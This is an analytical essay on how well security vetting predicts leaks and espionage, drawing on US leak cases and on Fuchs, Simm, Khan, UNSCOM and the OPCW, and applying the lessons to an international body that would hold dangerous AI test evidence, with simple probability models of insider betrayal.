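Herbig concludes that leaking differs from classic espionage mainly in who receives the secrets first. That describes the act fairly, and Franklin, who also talked to Israeli embassy officials, came close to ordinary spying. But leakers and spies look less alike as people. Herbig finds three common motives among the seven leakers: they objected to something they saw at work, enjoyed being treated as experts, or wanted to help someone. Money is not among them, although it was the most common motive among everyone in the database who began in 1990 or later. Her accounts of the seven focus on policy quarrels, vanity and sympathy, and hardly mention the debts and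 drinking that are so common in the files on spies of the 1980s.

The leakers had also held high clearances. Franklin had held a Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence for three decades, and Manning had the same level at 22. Kim was one of only 95 analysts entitled to read the CIA report he discussed. Kiriakou left the CIA in 2004, several years before the disclosures that sent him to prison, so checks on current staff would not have covered him.

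Sachtleben did have a serious hidden problem. Nine days after he spoke to the reporter, FBI agents in Indiana arrested him for possessing and distributing child pornography, in an investigation unrelated to the leak. Had vetting uncovered the crime earlier, the FBI would have removed him and, by coincidence, prevented the leak.

Seven cases are too few for reliable percentages, and small decisions about how to classify cases change the results. PERSEREC counts Samuel Morison, who sent classified photographs to a British magazine in 1984, as a spy because the recipients were not American. It leaves out Edward Snowden because no court has tried him.

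### Motives that arise on the job

Diaz joined the Navy's legal corps in 1995. In June 2004 the Navy sent him to Guantanamo for six months, a week after the Supreme Court had ruled that detainees there could challenge their detention in US courts. Lawyers who wanted to represent the detainees asked for their names, and the Pentagon refused. Diaz thought the refusal was illegal. On his last day in Cuba he cut a printout of the names into small pages and mailed it inside a valentine. No background investigation before 2004 could have found his objection, because the ruling and the refusal hadn't happened yet. His father had been sentenced to death in California, and Herbig thinks this made him feel more strongly about the issue, but an adjudicator could hardly bar everyone with a relative in prison.

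Kim's motive appeared just as late, but for a different reason. He usually avoided journalists and had told colleagues that he worried about leaks. In March 2009, a State Department public affairs officer asked him to talk to the Fox News reporter about North Korea. The reporter praised his expertise, and within three months Kim had discussed the CIA analysis. "Maybe it was my vanity," he told the FBI. The guidelines do not list a taste for flattery, which is common among experts.

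Most spies also decide to spy after an agency has cleared them, but a future spy's debts or failing marriage may leave a record outside the office. The secret work itself led Diaz to leak, and only his coworkers were in a position to see how he reacted to it.

### What the Army knew about Manning

The Army had plenty of warning that Manning, then known as Bradley, was in trouble. She had mood swings and outbursts of aggression, and threatened violence toward herself and others. She was struggling with her gender identity while military rules kept her from speaking openly about her sexuality, and she complained that she had nobody to talk to. Officers responded to each incident separately and missed the pattern. They had doubts about sending her to Iraq but badly needed capable analysts, and she arrived there in late 2009 with a Top Secret clearance.

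In 1983, Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, was in a situation very similar to Manning's. Both were young, hard to replace, and visibly distressed over an identity they had to hide. Carney gave secrets to a foreign service and Manning gave them to a website, but commanders would have prevented either loss by taking the person off classified work, without having to guess whether they would spy or leak. In these cases at least, vetting for spies and vetting for leakers would have led to the same decision, because both would have rested on the person being unfit for the job at the time.

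Manning's distress was not enough to predict a leak, however, since many troubled soldiers never disclose anything. She formed her reasons partly in Iraq, where she watched a video of an American helicopter firing on a group that included two Reuters journalists and found that her supervisor had no interest in corruption in the Iraqi police. She then copied whole archives onto discs labeled as music. Herbig judges that better information security and better management of the staff in the room where she worked would have prevented the theft.

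### Snowden's 2011 investigation

Snowden worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), where he looked after computer systems. USIS, a private company hired by the Office of Personnel Management, reinvestigated him in 2011. After he disclosed the NSA's surveillance programs in 2013, the office's inspector general told a Senate hearing that there might have been problems with that investigation.

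A government review, which The Wall Street Journal described that August, found that the investigators had not verified Snowden's account of an earlier security violation or properly followed up a trip to India that he had failed to report. It also found that they had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS of passing off at least 665,000 investigations as complete when it had not properly reviewed them.

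That was careless work, since the guidelines tell adjudicators to weigh past security violations. It is much less clear that a careful investigation would have stopped him. According to Herbig, he apparently began collecting documents in April 2012, so there was probably no theft to discover in 2011. She writes that he grew more disillusioned as he saw more of the surveillance programs. An investigator who had interviewed his colleagues might have heard that he complained about government policy, but many loyal technicians do the same.

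Edward Snowden's job mattered more to his leak than anything in his vetting file. He used software that searched the network automatically, and colleagues said he had also obtained their passwords, which he denies. By one estimate, he downloaded 1.7 million documents.

### Teixeira's supervisors

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Starting in 2022, he posted classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a small group on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

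Prosecutors told the court about warning signs from before Jack Teixeira had a clearance. His high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the local police refused him a firearms card because of those remarks. An adjudicator could reasonably have denied him a clearance as immature or possibly dangerous, but the remarks suggested a risk of violence and had no obvious connection with giving away secrets.

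The later signs were far more specific, but he kept his access throughout. In September 2022 colleagues saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket. The next month his superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. Early in 2023 a supervisor again caught him reading material unrelated to his job.

The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that members of the unit had known of as many as four suspicious incidents. Some deliberately withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that proper reporting could have ended the leaks several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Colleagues in the espionage cases also kept quiet about what they saw.

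Teixeira had no evident policy aim and seems to have wanted to impress his online friends, while Manning and Snowden saw themselves as whistleblowers. A questionnaire about beliefs would have put them in different categories, but all three went through large amounts of material they did not need for their work. Software can detect that behavior, but it would have been of little use against Kim or Sachtleben, who read what their jobs entitled them to read and then talked to a reporter.

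### A CIA analyst sentenced in 2025

Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016. On October 17, 2024, he printed and photographed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran, and they appeared on the messaging service Telegram the next day. According to the Justice Department, he had been taking documents home since that spring. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia less than a month after the leak. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and in June a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

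The CIA's entry polygraph already covered leaks when Rahman applied. *Deterring Leaks Through Polygraph Testing* (Aftergood, 2013) reported that in July 2012 the Director of National Intelligence told other agencies with polygraph programs to copy the CIA's practice of asking, before the test, whether people had given classified information to anyone unauthorized, "to include the media". Rahman presumably faced that question and could truthfully have said no.

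### Leaks that nobody traces

Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, and by Herbig's account none of the cases led to an indictment. Even if each suspect was guilty and was responsible for a separate leak, more than nine in ten of these leaks remained unsolved. Agencies presumably did not refer every leak they noticed. The FBI interviewed 550 people in a year about the Yemen bomb story without finding enough evidence to name Sachtleben. It found enough only after the Justice Department obtained records for 20 of the Associated Press's phone lines.

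Nobody knows the base rate of leaking, but it must be a good deal higher than that of espionage. The 153 referrals in five years average about 30 a year, compared with roughly two known spies a year who held a clearance when they began. One leaker could account for several referrals, but the gap is large. A higher base rate makes any test more useful.

It is hard to test whether vetting predicts leaks because the leakers who are identified could easily be unrepresentative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 employees leak and investigators identify nine. The other 91 would make up less than 1 percent of the employees presumed loyal, too few to spoil a comparison. But if half of all leakers were senior officials whom nobody investigated, researchers would wrongly conclude that leakers are junior people who send careless emails.

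Prosecutions probably reflect whom the government chooses to charge as well as who leaks, so they are an imperfect guide to what leakers are like. The Daily Herald notes that leaks occur in every administration and that officials themselves float policies in the press to see how people react. Herbig cites counts of hundreds of leaks a year, many of which originated with the government. In *Jeff Stein on the Trump Administration's Polygraph Crusade Against Leakers*, the journalist recalled a Justice Department inspector general who called leak inquiries "a fool's errand" because they often led back to political appointees. Kim's lawyers argued that conversations like his were normal in Washington, and the prosecutor replied, correctly as a matter of law, that this was no excuse.

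### The Pentagon's polygraph inquiry of 2026

In July 2026, news reports said the United States was rationing missile interceptors after several months of war with Iran. President Trump denied a general shortage but conceded that some weapons were in tighter supply, and he threatened "long-term jail sentences" for whoever had released the information. Investigators then gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which plans for and advises the military leadership. They asked them whether they had given journalists classified information, including information about munitions in August, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon gives polygraphs to Joint Staff officials in attempt to find leak* (2026).

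CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that those tested included some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was not among them, according to The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). Two sources told CBS that nobody had failed (Anzalone, 2026, *Dozens of Joint Staff Members Given Polygraphs in Hunt for Leakers*).

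An inquiry like this has advantages over routine screening. Investigators knew that a leak had happened, roughly when, and what it concerned, so they could ask a question with a definite answer instead of one about a whole career. They could also limit testing to people who had seen the figures. The Joint Staff employs between 1,500 and 2,000 people, and testing only 50 of them raises the odds that a person who fails is the leaker. Investigators can then look for phone calls or emails around a known date.

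The advantages disappear if the source worked elsewhere, such as at the White House or in a military command overseas. Several people may also have talked, since multiple outlets carried such stories. The examiners asked about any disclosure to the press as well as about the munitions, which reintroduced some of the vagueness of a screening test.

Fifty passes are only weak evidence that the leaker was not in the group. At the stricter of the National Research Council's two illustrative settings, a test flags about 16 percent of truthful people, and the chance that 50 truthful people would all pass is about 1 in 6,000. The examiners must therefore have been much more lenient, or have accepted innocent explanations for many reactions. The council's lenient setting catches only two liars in ten. If there was a 50 percent chance beforehand that a single leaker was among the 50, fifty passes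 at that setting would lower it only to about 44 percent. A test that caught half of all liars would lower it to 33 percent. Since the question was narrower than in screening, the tests may have done better than the council's example, but even then they would not have cleared the Joint Staff.

Donald Guter, a retired rear admiral, called the inquiry "unprecedented" and said he had never seen polygraphs used so broadly or at such a senior level. It was larger than earlier leak inquiries, but similar ones had happened before. During the Reagan years, 25 people took lie tests at the request of Frank Carlucci, then the deputy defense secretary, as the Pentagon searched for the source of a disclosure. Officials admitted that the machines had limited value, and one said leaks were "the name of the game", according to the news report *25 TAKE LIE TESTS AS PENTAGON SEEKS DISCLOSURE SOURCE*.

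The Trump administration also turned to polygraphs in 2025. The FBI confirmed in April that it was using them to look for employees who talked to the press, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). At the Pentagon, an aide to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a polygraph test, and the results were inconclusive. The Spokesman-Review reported that Hegseth had threatened to test two top officers, including Lieutenant General Douglas Sims, the director of the Joint Staff, and later decided not to promote Sims to four-star general. Whatever the reason, officers who read about the decision could easily conclude that suspicion of leaking alone would hurt a career.

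Critics attack both the science behind the polygraph and the Pentagon's motive for using it. O'Neill, the former CIA officer, called the Pentagon's tests "more theater than fact". In an earlier Defense One article (2025), he raised the common objection that fear or anger can pass for deceit. When the Pentagon planned nondisclosure agreements and more polygraphs in the fall of 2025, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the plan intimidation. AntiPolygraph.org, which published the piece on Stein, claims that no documented federal leak inquiry has ever been solved by a polygraph. The group campaigns against the test, but none of Herbig's seven cases contradicts its claim.

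The Pentagon would not discuss the tests and said only that it takes all leaks of classified information extremely seriously. Tom McCuin, a retired Army Reserve public affairs officer, has made a fuller case on ClearanceJobs for polygraphing suspected leakers. He agrees with a friend that the machine is often little more than a prop, but says that the threat of it draws out admissions and considers it "worth a shot". No admission from the 2026 inquiry had become public by early September, so by that standard it had achieved little. The inquiry may have frightened other officials into silence, but nobody outside the Pentagon can measure that.

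### What counts as a correct prediction

People who want strict prosecution argue that leakers put their own moral judgment above rules they had agreed to follow. On this view, vetting has failed whenever someone an agency cleared becomes a leaker. The damage can be serious even when the motive is trivial. Press reports suggested that Sachtleben's leak forced the hurried rescue of an informer inside al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen who had been chosen to carry the bomb.

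Others argue that leaks check a government that classifies too much and sometimes hides its own misconduct. The government released the names of the Guantanamo detainees in April 2006, after a Freedom of Information suit, but a court-martial still convicted Diaz the following year. Witnesses testified that codes on his printout revealed intelligence sources and methods. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden had exposed, was illegal. People who hold this view might say that the Navy made no mistake in giving Diaz a clearance.

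Snowden's case is harder to classify. The same archive revealed that the NSA was tracking Chinese hackers inside American defense programs and planning countermeasures, and the leak alerted the Chinese. Even a person who welcomed the disclosures about phone records could count that disclosure as a security failure. The court also ruled four years after an adjudicator would have had to decide about him, and vetting officials cannot predict which disclosures judges will later vindicate.

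The choice between the two views affects how we judge past cases more than how useful any practical test is. Suppose an agency refused 100 applicants because they had campaigned against government surveillance, and three of them would have leaked. A critic who condemns all leaks would count three correct refusals and 97 mistakes. If one of the three would have exposed an illegal program, someone who considers such leaks justified would count two correct refusals and 98 mistakes. The rule is bad either way, and it would also keep out people likely to object when a program breaks the law.

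Agencies could instead assess only whether a person will follow the rules for handling secrets, and leave courts and Congress to judge the exceptions. They would then need to give employees a lawful and trusted way to complain. Diaz admitted at his sentencing that he could have registered his disapproval in other ways. Five of Herbig's seven leakers objected to something the government was doing, and some of them might have used a credible complaints office instead of leaking. Such an office would not have stopped Kim or Sachtleben, who liked being asked for information.

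## What vetting could do for an international body holding hazardous AI evidence

National vetting is meant to find people who will be loyal to one state. An international body that assessed dangerous AI capabilities would need staff who keep evidence secret even from their own governments, and those governments might see handing it over as loyal service.

Suppose an inspector reads the log of a test in which an AI system broke into a well-defended network. An official from her own country asks for a copy so that its hospitals and power companies can close the same gaps. She has no debts, drinks little and has never broken the law, and sharing the log would help protect her country. If she agrees, her government also gets a plan for attacking similar networks, which the other member states never meant it to have.

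The American guidelines would be of little use here. They list relatives, property and loyalties in another country as concerns, but everyone at an international body has such ties to some member state. Staff would normally have divided loyalties, a growing motive among American spies.

The closest evidence comes from earlier projects and organizations in which several states shared nuclear, chemical or military secrets.

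### Clearances that other states took on trust

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who fled the Nazis to Britain in 1933 and later became a British citizen, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain had cleared him in 1941 for its atomic bomb project, and from 1943 he worked on the American one, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an essay by British government historians.

MI5, Britain's security service, had concerns about Fuchs before he joined. But *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) recounts that Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him, and that wartime officials were clearing many scientists with communist sympathies whom they would have refused in peacetime. Vetters had raised the right concern, but officials decided that winning the war mattered more.

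The United States then relied on Britain's decision. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, admitted Fuchs because the British mission assured him that British security had cleared all the mission's members, according to the FBI's file on the case. Nobody asked the FBI to investigate. When Fuchs needed access again in 1947, the US Atomic Energy Commission approved it 16 days after the date on the British request, and the FBI found no record that the commission had asked for a check. The commission's policy was to accept the clearances Britain and Canada gave their own people, as those countries accepted American clearances.

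An American investigation of Fuchs in 1943 might have found more, since his sister's neighbors might have told investigators about her husband. In September 1949 the FBI told British intelligence that the husband had belonged to the Communist Party in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that a captured German document listed Fuchs among Communists and Soviet agents.

Checking Fuchs again did not expose him. The security officer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center, reported concerns about him in late 1946, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Intercepted Soviet messages eventually led investigators to him. Even then, according to The National Archives in London, the investigation produced no evidence of espionage, and his conviction in 1950 rested entirely on his confession.

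NATO and the European Union still depend on national clearances. An Estonian who wants a NATO post that involves secrets must first pass a check in Estonia, and the Dutch security service generally issues such clearances only to Dutch nationals (AIVD's *Clearance for NATO, EU and ESA*). This makes sense because a person's own country usually has the most records about them, but it also means that all the other members depend on that country's security office.

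Herman Simm ran that office in Estonia between 2004 and 2006. He exchanged secret documents with NATO and the EU and issued the certificates that officials needed to read them. He was also a spy for Russian intelligence, for which he collected at least 362 classified documents belonging to foreign states and international organizations, according to the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008*. A classified NATO report called him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history (Maclean's, *The damage done by Simm is now said to be considerable*).

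Simm had been a police officer in Soviet times and a KGB informant from 1985. The KGB left no lists of its agents behind in Estonia, so investigators would have had trouble finding the connection. In 1995 he lost his job as head of the national police, joined the Defense Ministry and agreed to work for a Russian intelligence officer who had once served in the Estonian KGB. The Security Police attribute his decision to resentment, a craving for recognition, and money.

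Estonian law gave the Security Police ten days to check Simm in 1995. They found no reason to refuse him then or at any later check. The interior minister said that Simm had passed "very serious checks" as recently as the first half of 2007, and that NATO partners had examined him exhaustively too (Withers, 2008, *Simm had security clearance in 2007*). The Security Police wrote in their defense that Russia had not yet recruited him at the time of the security check. That may be true of the first check, but by their own dates he was collecting secrets from the summer of 1995 and received top secret access that November, so he was already spying during every later check.

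The United States admitted Fuchs on Britain's judgment alone. If ten states accept the same investigation, the person has still been investigated only once. In March 1950 the FBI suggested that the foreign government hand over a written report of its inquiry and that the person complete a questionnaire the FBI could see. An AI body could ask for the same. Some governments would refuse to share their files, but the body could still compare the questionnaire with public records and call former employers. A second check can also fail, as it did when Estonia's NATO partners checked Simm.

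Sharing files would not solve the problem of a state that wants its inspector to report back to it. Such a state would ideally send an able expert with a clean record, and its security service could truthfully certify that she is reliable. The check might even make matters worse, because a government that decides which of its citizens may serve can reject the independent-minded ones and send those most likely to do what it asks.

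### What Khan's clearance did not cover

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and German project. Urenco was developing gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. *The Khan Affair (1972-1979)* (2021), a summary of a British government file, describes what went wrong.

The file lists Khan's clearance as "restricted" on one page and "secret" on another. Either way, the three partner countries had to approve any outsider who worked on the project, and nobody asked them about Khan. The Dutch later forced a security officer to retire over this. Khan spent 16 days translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge, and he took papers home, where his wife helped him translate. Staff saw him carrying a notepad in the production area.

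Officials assumed that anyone with a clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, even though the clearance system was built to protect classified documents in general and was not designed to assess whether an engineer might help another country build a bomb. An AI body that accepted national clearances could make the same mistake. Investigators may clear someone to read military plans without ever considering whether she would give a powerful AI system to a government that lacks one.

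Khan's motive may not have existed when he was hired. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The British file contains no sign that he took the job to steal, and Pakistan regarded him as serving his country.

According to the British file, nobody had grounds to suspect Khan before 1975, but the Carnegie Endowment's chronology says Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he started, because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his work. If so, the useful warning came from his behavior at work and had little to do with his background. The Dutch government's inquiry could not conclusively establish that he had deliberately kept secret data or passed them on (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). The summary of the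 British file, however, concludes that he did pass secrets to Pakistan.

The Dutch took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975 but did not tell their partners why. In December 1979 a British member of Parliament asked why the Dutch had kept silent "for four long years" (Hansard, 1979). The prime minister replied the next month that a Dutch report had examined how well officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, but said she could not discuss it because she had received it in confidence (Hansard, 1980). American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that the Americans could keep watching him.

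This silence is a serious problem for any international body, because intelligence services have exposed far more spies than vetting has. A body without an intelligence service would depend on its member states for warnings. A state that discovers a spy among the inspectors may keep quiet so that it can watch him, or to avoid embarrassment if he is its own citizen. A treaty could require members to report such discoveries within days, but a state could always claim that it was not yet sure the inspector was a spy.

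### Inspectors on national payrolls

The UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, spent most of the 1990s finding and destroying Iraq's banned weapons. A former official recalled in a UN oral history that governments supplied its professional staff and the UN paid only for support staff. The Mail & Guardian later listed this arrangement among UNSCOM's flaws, because inspectors could be accused of being loyal first to their own countries.

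In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. The inspectors wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The United States reportedly gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the intercepted material that concerned disarmament, kept the rest, and used some of what it kept to help choose targets for air strikes in December 1998 (Arms Control Today, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*).

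The Washington Post then reported a second operation, which the United States had concealed from UNSCOM. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the Post's sources, the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

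If the Post was right, better character checks on the technicians would not have helped. They had presumably passed American vetting and were doing what their government asked, so an adjudicator in Washington would have considered them loyal and dependable.

The spying damaged UNSCOM's remaining credibility, but it did not end the inspections, because Iraq had barred the inspectors in August 1998, months before these reports. France wanted a new system that did not use officials on loan from governments (RFE/RL), and Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM.

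A UN panel proposed that future inspectors be international civil servants and that intelligence should flow "one-way only", from governments to the inspectors (Iraq Inquiry). UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, employed its own staff, according to its *Basic facts*. Its chairman, Hans Blix, recruited from 44 countries, about three times as many as before. Only a quarter of his team of 270 came from UNSCOM, and he threatened to dismiss anyone caught spying.

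These reforms mostly changed whom the inspectors worked for. An inspector whose salary and next promotion come from a ministry in her home country risks both by refusing its requests. A contract with the international body reduces that pressure, particularly if it is long and includes a pension. Some pressure remains, because her parents may still live in her home country and she may want to work there again.

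New contracts would not have revealed a hidden antenna either. An AI body would have the same problem with donated computers and software, so it would need to buy and inspect its own, or have engineers from rival states jointly examine everything.

### A leak without a foreign power

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In May 2019 a website critical of the investigation published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors, whom it called A and B, had broken the organisation's confidentiality rules.

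The OPCW first hired Inspector A in 1997 and rehired him in 2016. It first hired Inspector B in 1998 and rehired him in 2015. Both had been team leaders and had signed secrecy agreements that remained binding after they left. According to the OPCW, Inspector A gave university professors a USB drive containing files at the organization's highest level of secrecy and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The OPCW also found that Inspector B kept discussing secret material with staff after his contract ended. The investigators could not establish that either man had sent the assessment to the website, and they could not compel either man to answer questions.

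The OPCW's report describes a dispute about evidence, in which both men rejected the official conclusions and Inspector B also tried to recruit others to his campaign. It does not accuse either man of working for a government or taking money. A background check in 2015 or 2016 could not have predicted their reaction to an attack that had not yet happened.

An AI body would hire similar people, experts whose job is to reach their own conclusions, and some of them would eventually think that an official finding was dangerously wrong. If the body let them record a dissent and have it reviewed by outside experts with access to the same files, fewer would feel a need to take their objections outside it. The OPCW's remedies were more training, a yearly signed statement by all staff, and a review comparing its rules with those of six other organizations, but it did not announce stricter vetting.

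The OPCW also had difficulty disciplining the two men. One of them, Brendan Whelan, appealed to the tribunal that hears employment disputes at many international organizations. In 2026 it ruled that the OPCW had denied him due process and awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had asked for (Al-Bab, *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right*, 2026). The case did not concern whether he was right about Douma. Whelan says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction against him (Whelan, 2026).

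The Estonian authorities faced a similar constraint with Simm, since they could refuse him access only for reasons that a court would uphold. An international body would often have weaker grounds, such as a secret tip from a member state that it could not show to the accused employee or the judges. It could more easily defend moving the employee to work without access, at full pay, while it investigated the tip.

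Member states can also attack a body directly. Russia belongs to the OPCW, but its agents tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network, and vetting staff would not have stopped them. Russia also secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and its foreign minister quoted the report at a news conference (Al-Bab, *Denying the Obvious*).

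### How long a stolen copy stays dangerous

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for years. Even if the police find one copy, they cannot know how many others exist. The Dutch could take Khan off the project, but he kept what he had learned. Fuchs's case took even longer to solve. The FBI did not establish until August 1949 that he had written a document that had reached Soviet intelligence in June 1944.

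A single betrayal can therefore cause a permanent loss, but this depends on the file, because some AI evidence becomes much less dangerous with time. The following are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Stolen evidence | What would make the copy much less dangerous | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an attack through particular software flaws | Everyone installs fixes for the flaws | Weeks on well-run networks, years on neglected ones |
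| Wording that gets an AI system to ignore its safeguards | The company changes the safeguards or withdraws the system | Days or weeks, but it would keep working on any copy outside the company's control |
| Questions from a secret test | The body writes a new test | Months |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system | An equally capable system becomes freely available, so the thief gains little | Months or years |
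| Working instructions for a biological weapon | Doctors have an effective vaccine or treatment | Many years, perhaps never |

Readers could still learn a general method from an attack log after software companies had fixed the flaws it exploits, but the exact steps, which are its most dangerous part, would mostly stop working. The body could therefore show the full log to a few people at first and give it to the rest of the staff after the fixes.

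Waiting would not help with the weapon instructions. The safest course may be for the body never to hold them. Inspectors could watch the test at the company, record that the AI system had produced working instructions, and leave without a copy. They would then find it harder to convince a government that doubted their account.

### An estimate for a small body

If one copy can do lasting harm, the body needs to know the chance that anyone at all will betray it. Suppose that 100 people can read a dangerous file and that each has a 1 percent chance of passing it on at some point during their service. These numbers are invented. If the decisions are independent, the chance that nobody betrays the body is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one betrayal is the remaining 63 percent. For n people who each have a risk p, the formula is:

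chance of at least one betrayal = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares vetting that halves each person's risk with a cut in the number of people who have access.

| Risk per person before vetting | 100 people, no vetting | 100 people, vetted | 10 people, no vetting | 10 people, vetted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 39 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
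| 5 percent | 99 percent | 92 percent | 40 percent | 22 percent |

In every row, cutting access from 100 people to 10 reduces the chance of a betrayal far more than vetting does. Vetting would have to remove about nine-tenths of each person's risk to do as well with all 100 people. Nobody has shown that it removes even half. If it removed a tenth, the 63 percent chance of a betrayal would fall only to about 60 percent.

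The result depends heavily on the risk per person, which is unknown. The United States has about two known cases a year among four million cleared people, or about one person in 67,000 over a thirty-year career. At that rate, a group of 100 people would have a 0.15 percent chance of producing a spy. The true risk at an AI body could be much higher, because its staff would handle material that a dozen governments badly want and might see little wrong in helping their own country. It is a guess whether these factors would raise the risk to 1 percent.

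It is also doubtful that each person's risk is independent of the others', because a government can ask all its citizens on the staff at once. Suppose the 100 people come from ten states, ten from each, and each state has a 1 percent chance of ordering all its people to hand over the file. If they always obey and nobody acts alone, each person's risk is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one betrayal is now about 10 percent. Limiting access to ten people, one from each state, would leave that chance unchanged, because ten governments could still give the order. Limiting it to ten people from only two states would lower the chance to about 2 percent. Vetting individuals would change these figures only if it found people willing to refuse an order.

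A body worried about governments should therefore limit the number of states whose citizens can read the full file. That would be hard to negotiate, because each state will want its own expert to see the evidence before it accepts the result. One compromise is to let a few people read the whole file and give everyone else a version without the dangerous steps.

Cutting access may also increase the risk per person, because foreign intelligence services would concentrate on the few who remain. If each of the ten then had a 3 percent risk, the chance of at least one betrayal would be about 26 percent, still well below 63 percent. The benefit would disappear only if each person's risk rose to nearly 10 percent.

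Turnover can undo the cut less noticeably. If ten posts change hands every three years, 100 people will have held them after thirty years. For a file that stays dangerous that long, the risk is back at 63 percent, so the body would do better to keep good people longer or destroy the file.

The body can also lower its risk by shortening the time the file stays dangerous. If the 1 percent is a yearly risk, 100 people have a 63 percent chance of at least one betrayal in a year. If the file is dangerous for only six months, the chance is about 39 percent, the same as if vetting had halved everyone's risk. Getting software companies to fix flaws faster may be easier than improving vetting that much.

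The body could also require two people from rival states to open the file together. If each of ten people independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to betray the body, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.4 percent, and those two would still have to find each other. The rule gives less protection against someone who follows it while reading the file and later discloses the important part from memory.

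### What vetting could buy

Vetting could still help a small body turn away people with obvious problems, such as an applicant who conceals a recent job with an intelligence service or owes money to someone close to a government. With only a hundred staff to vet, the body could conduct long interviews and call people the applicant had not named as references. It could also require several states to approve each person with access, and check that the approvals had arrived. Following that rule in 1972 would have given Britain and West Germany a chance to object to Khan.

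Deterrence would probably be weaker than in a national agency. An American who spies for Russia risks life in prison, but an inspector who passes evidence to her own government may face nothing worse than dismissal, because prosecuting her would be up to that government. Member states could agree to criminalize such disclosures under their own laws, but a state that had requested the evidence would have little reason to bring charges. The body would have a better chance of deterring people who act alone, because their governments might be willing to punish them.

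Vetting's largest benefit may be persuading states and companies to share evidence at all. When Britain arrested Fuchs, talks on atomic cooperation among Britain, the United States and Canada stopped. The British government then introduced positive vetting, a more intrusive inquiry into people in atomic work, partly to convince the Americans that it took security seriously. Before Estonia joined NATO, experts examined its system for protecting secrets and found that it met the alliance's requirements. An AI company asked to reveal its most dangerous test results would probably want similar assurance. But such assurance can be false, as Simm had already been spying for years when Estonia passed that examination.

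Vetting in an international setting can also turn into suspicion of foreigners. Harwell's security officer thought it necessary to doubt foreign-born scientists because they had spent years in other countries. After Fuchs's arrest, MI5 intercepted the communications of several of his colleagues, including Peierls, and tighter security rules kept some other scientists out of secret work. Peierls, like Fuchs, was a German refugee, and MI5's inquiries before the arrest had found little against him beyond a Russian wife and a visit to Russia in 1937. A ban on German-born scientists would have kept Fuchs out of the British project, but it would also have excluded Peierls, a key figure in early atomic research. An international body could not adopt such a rule, because every member of its staff is a foreigner to most of the others.
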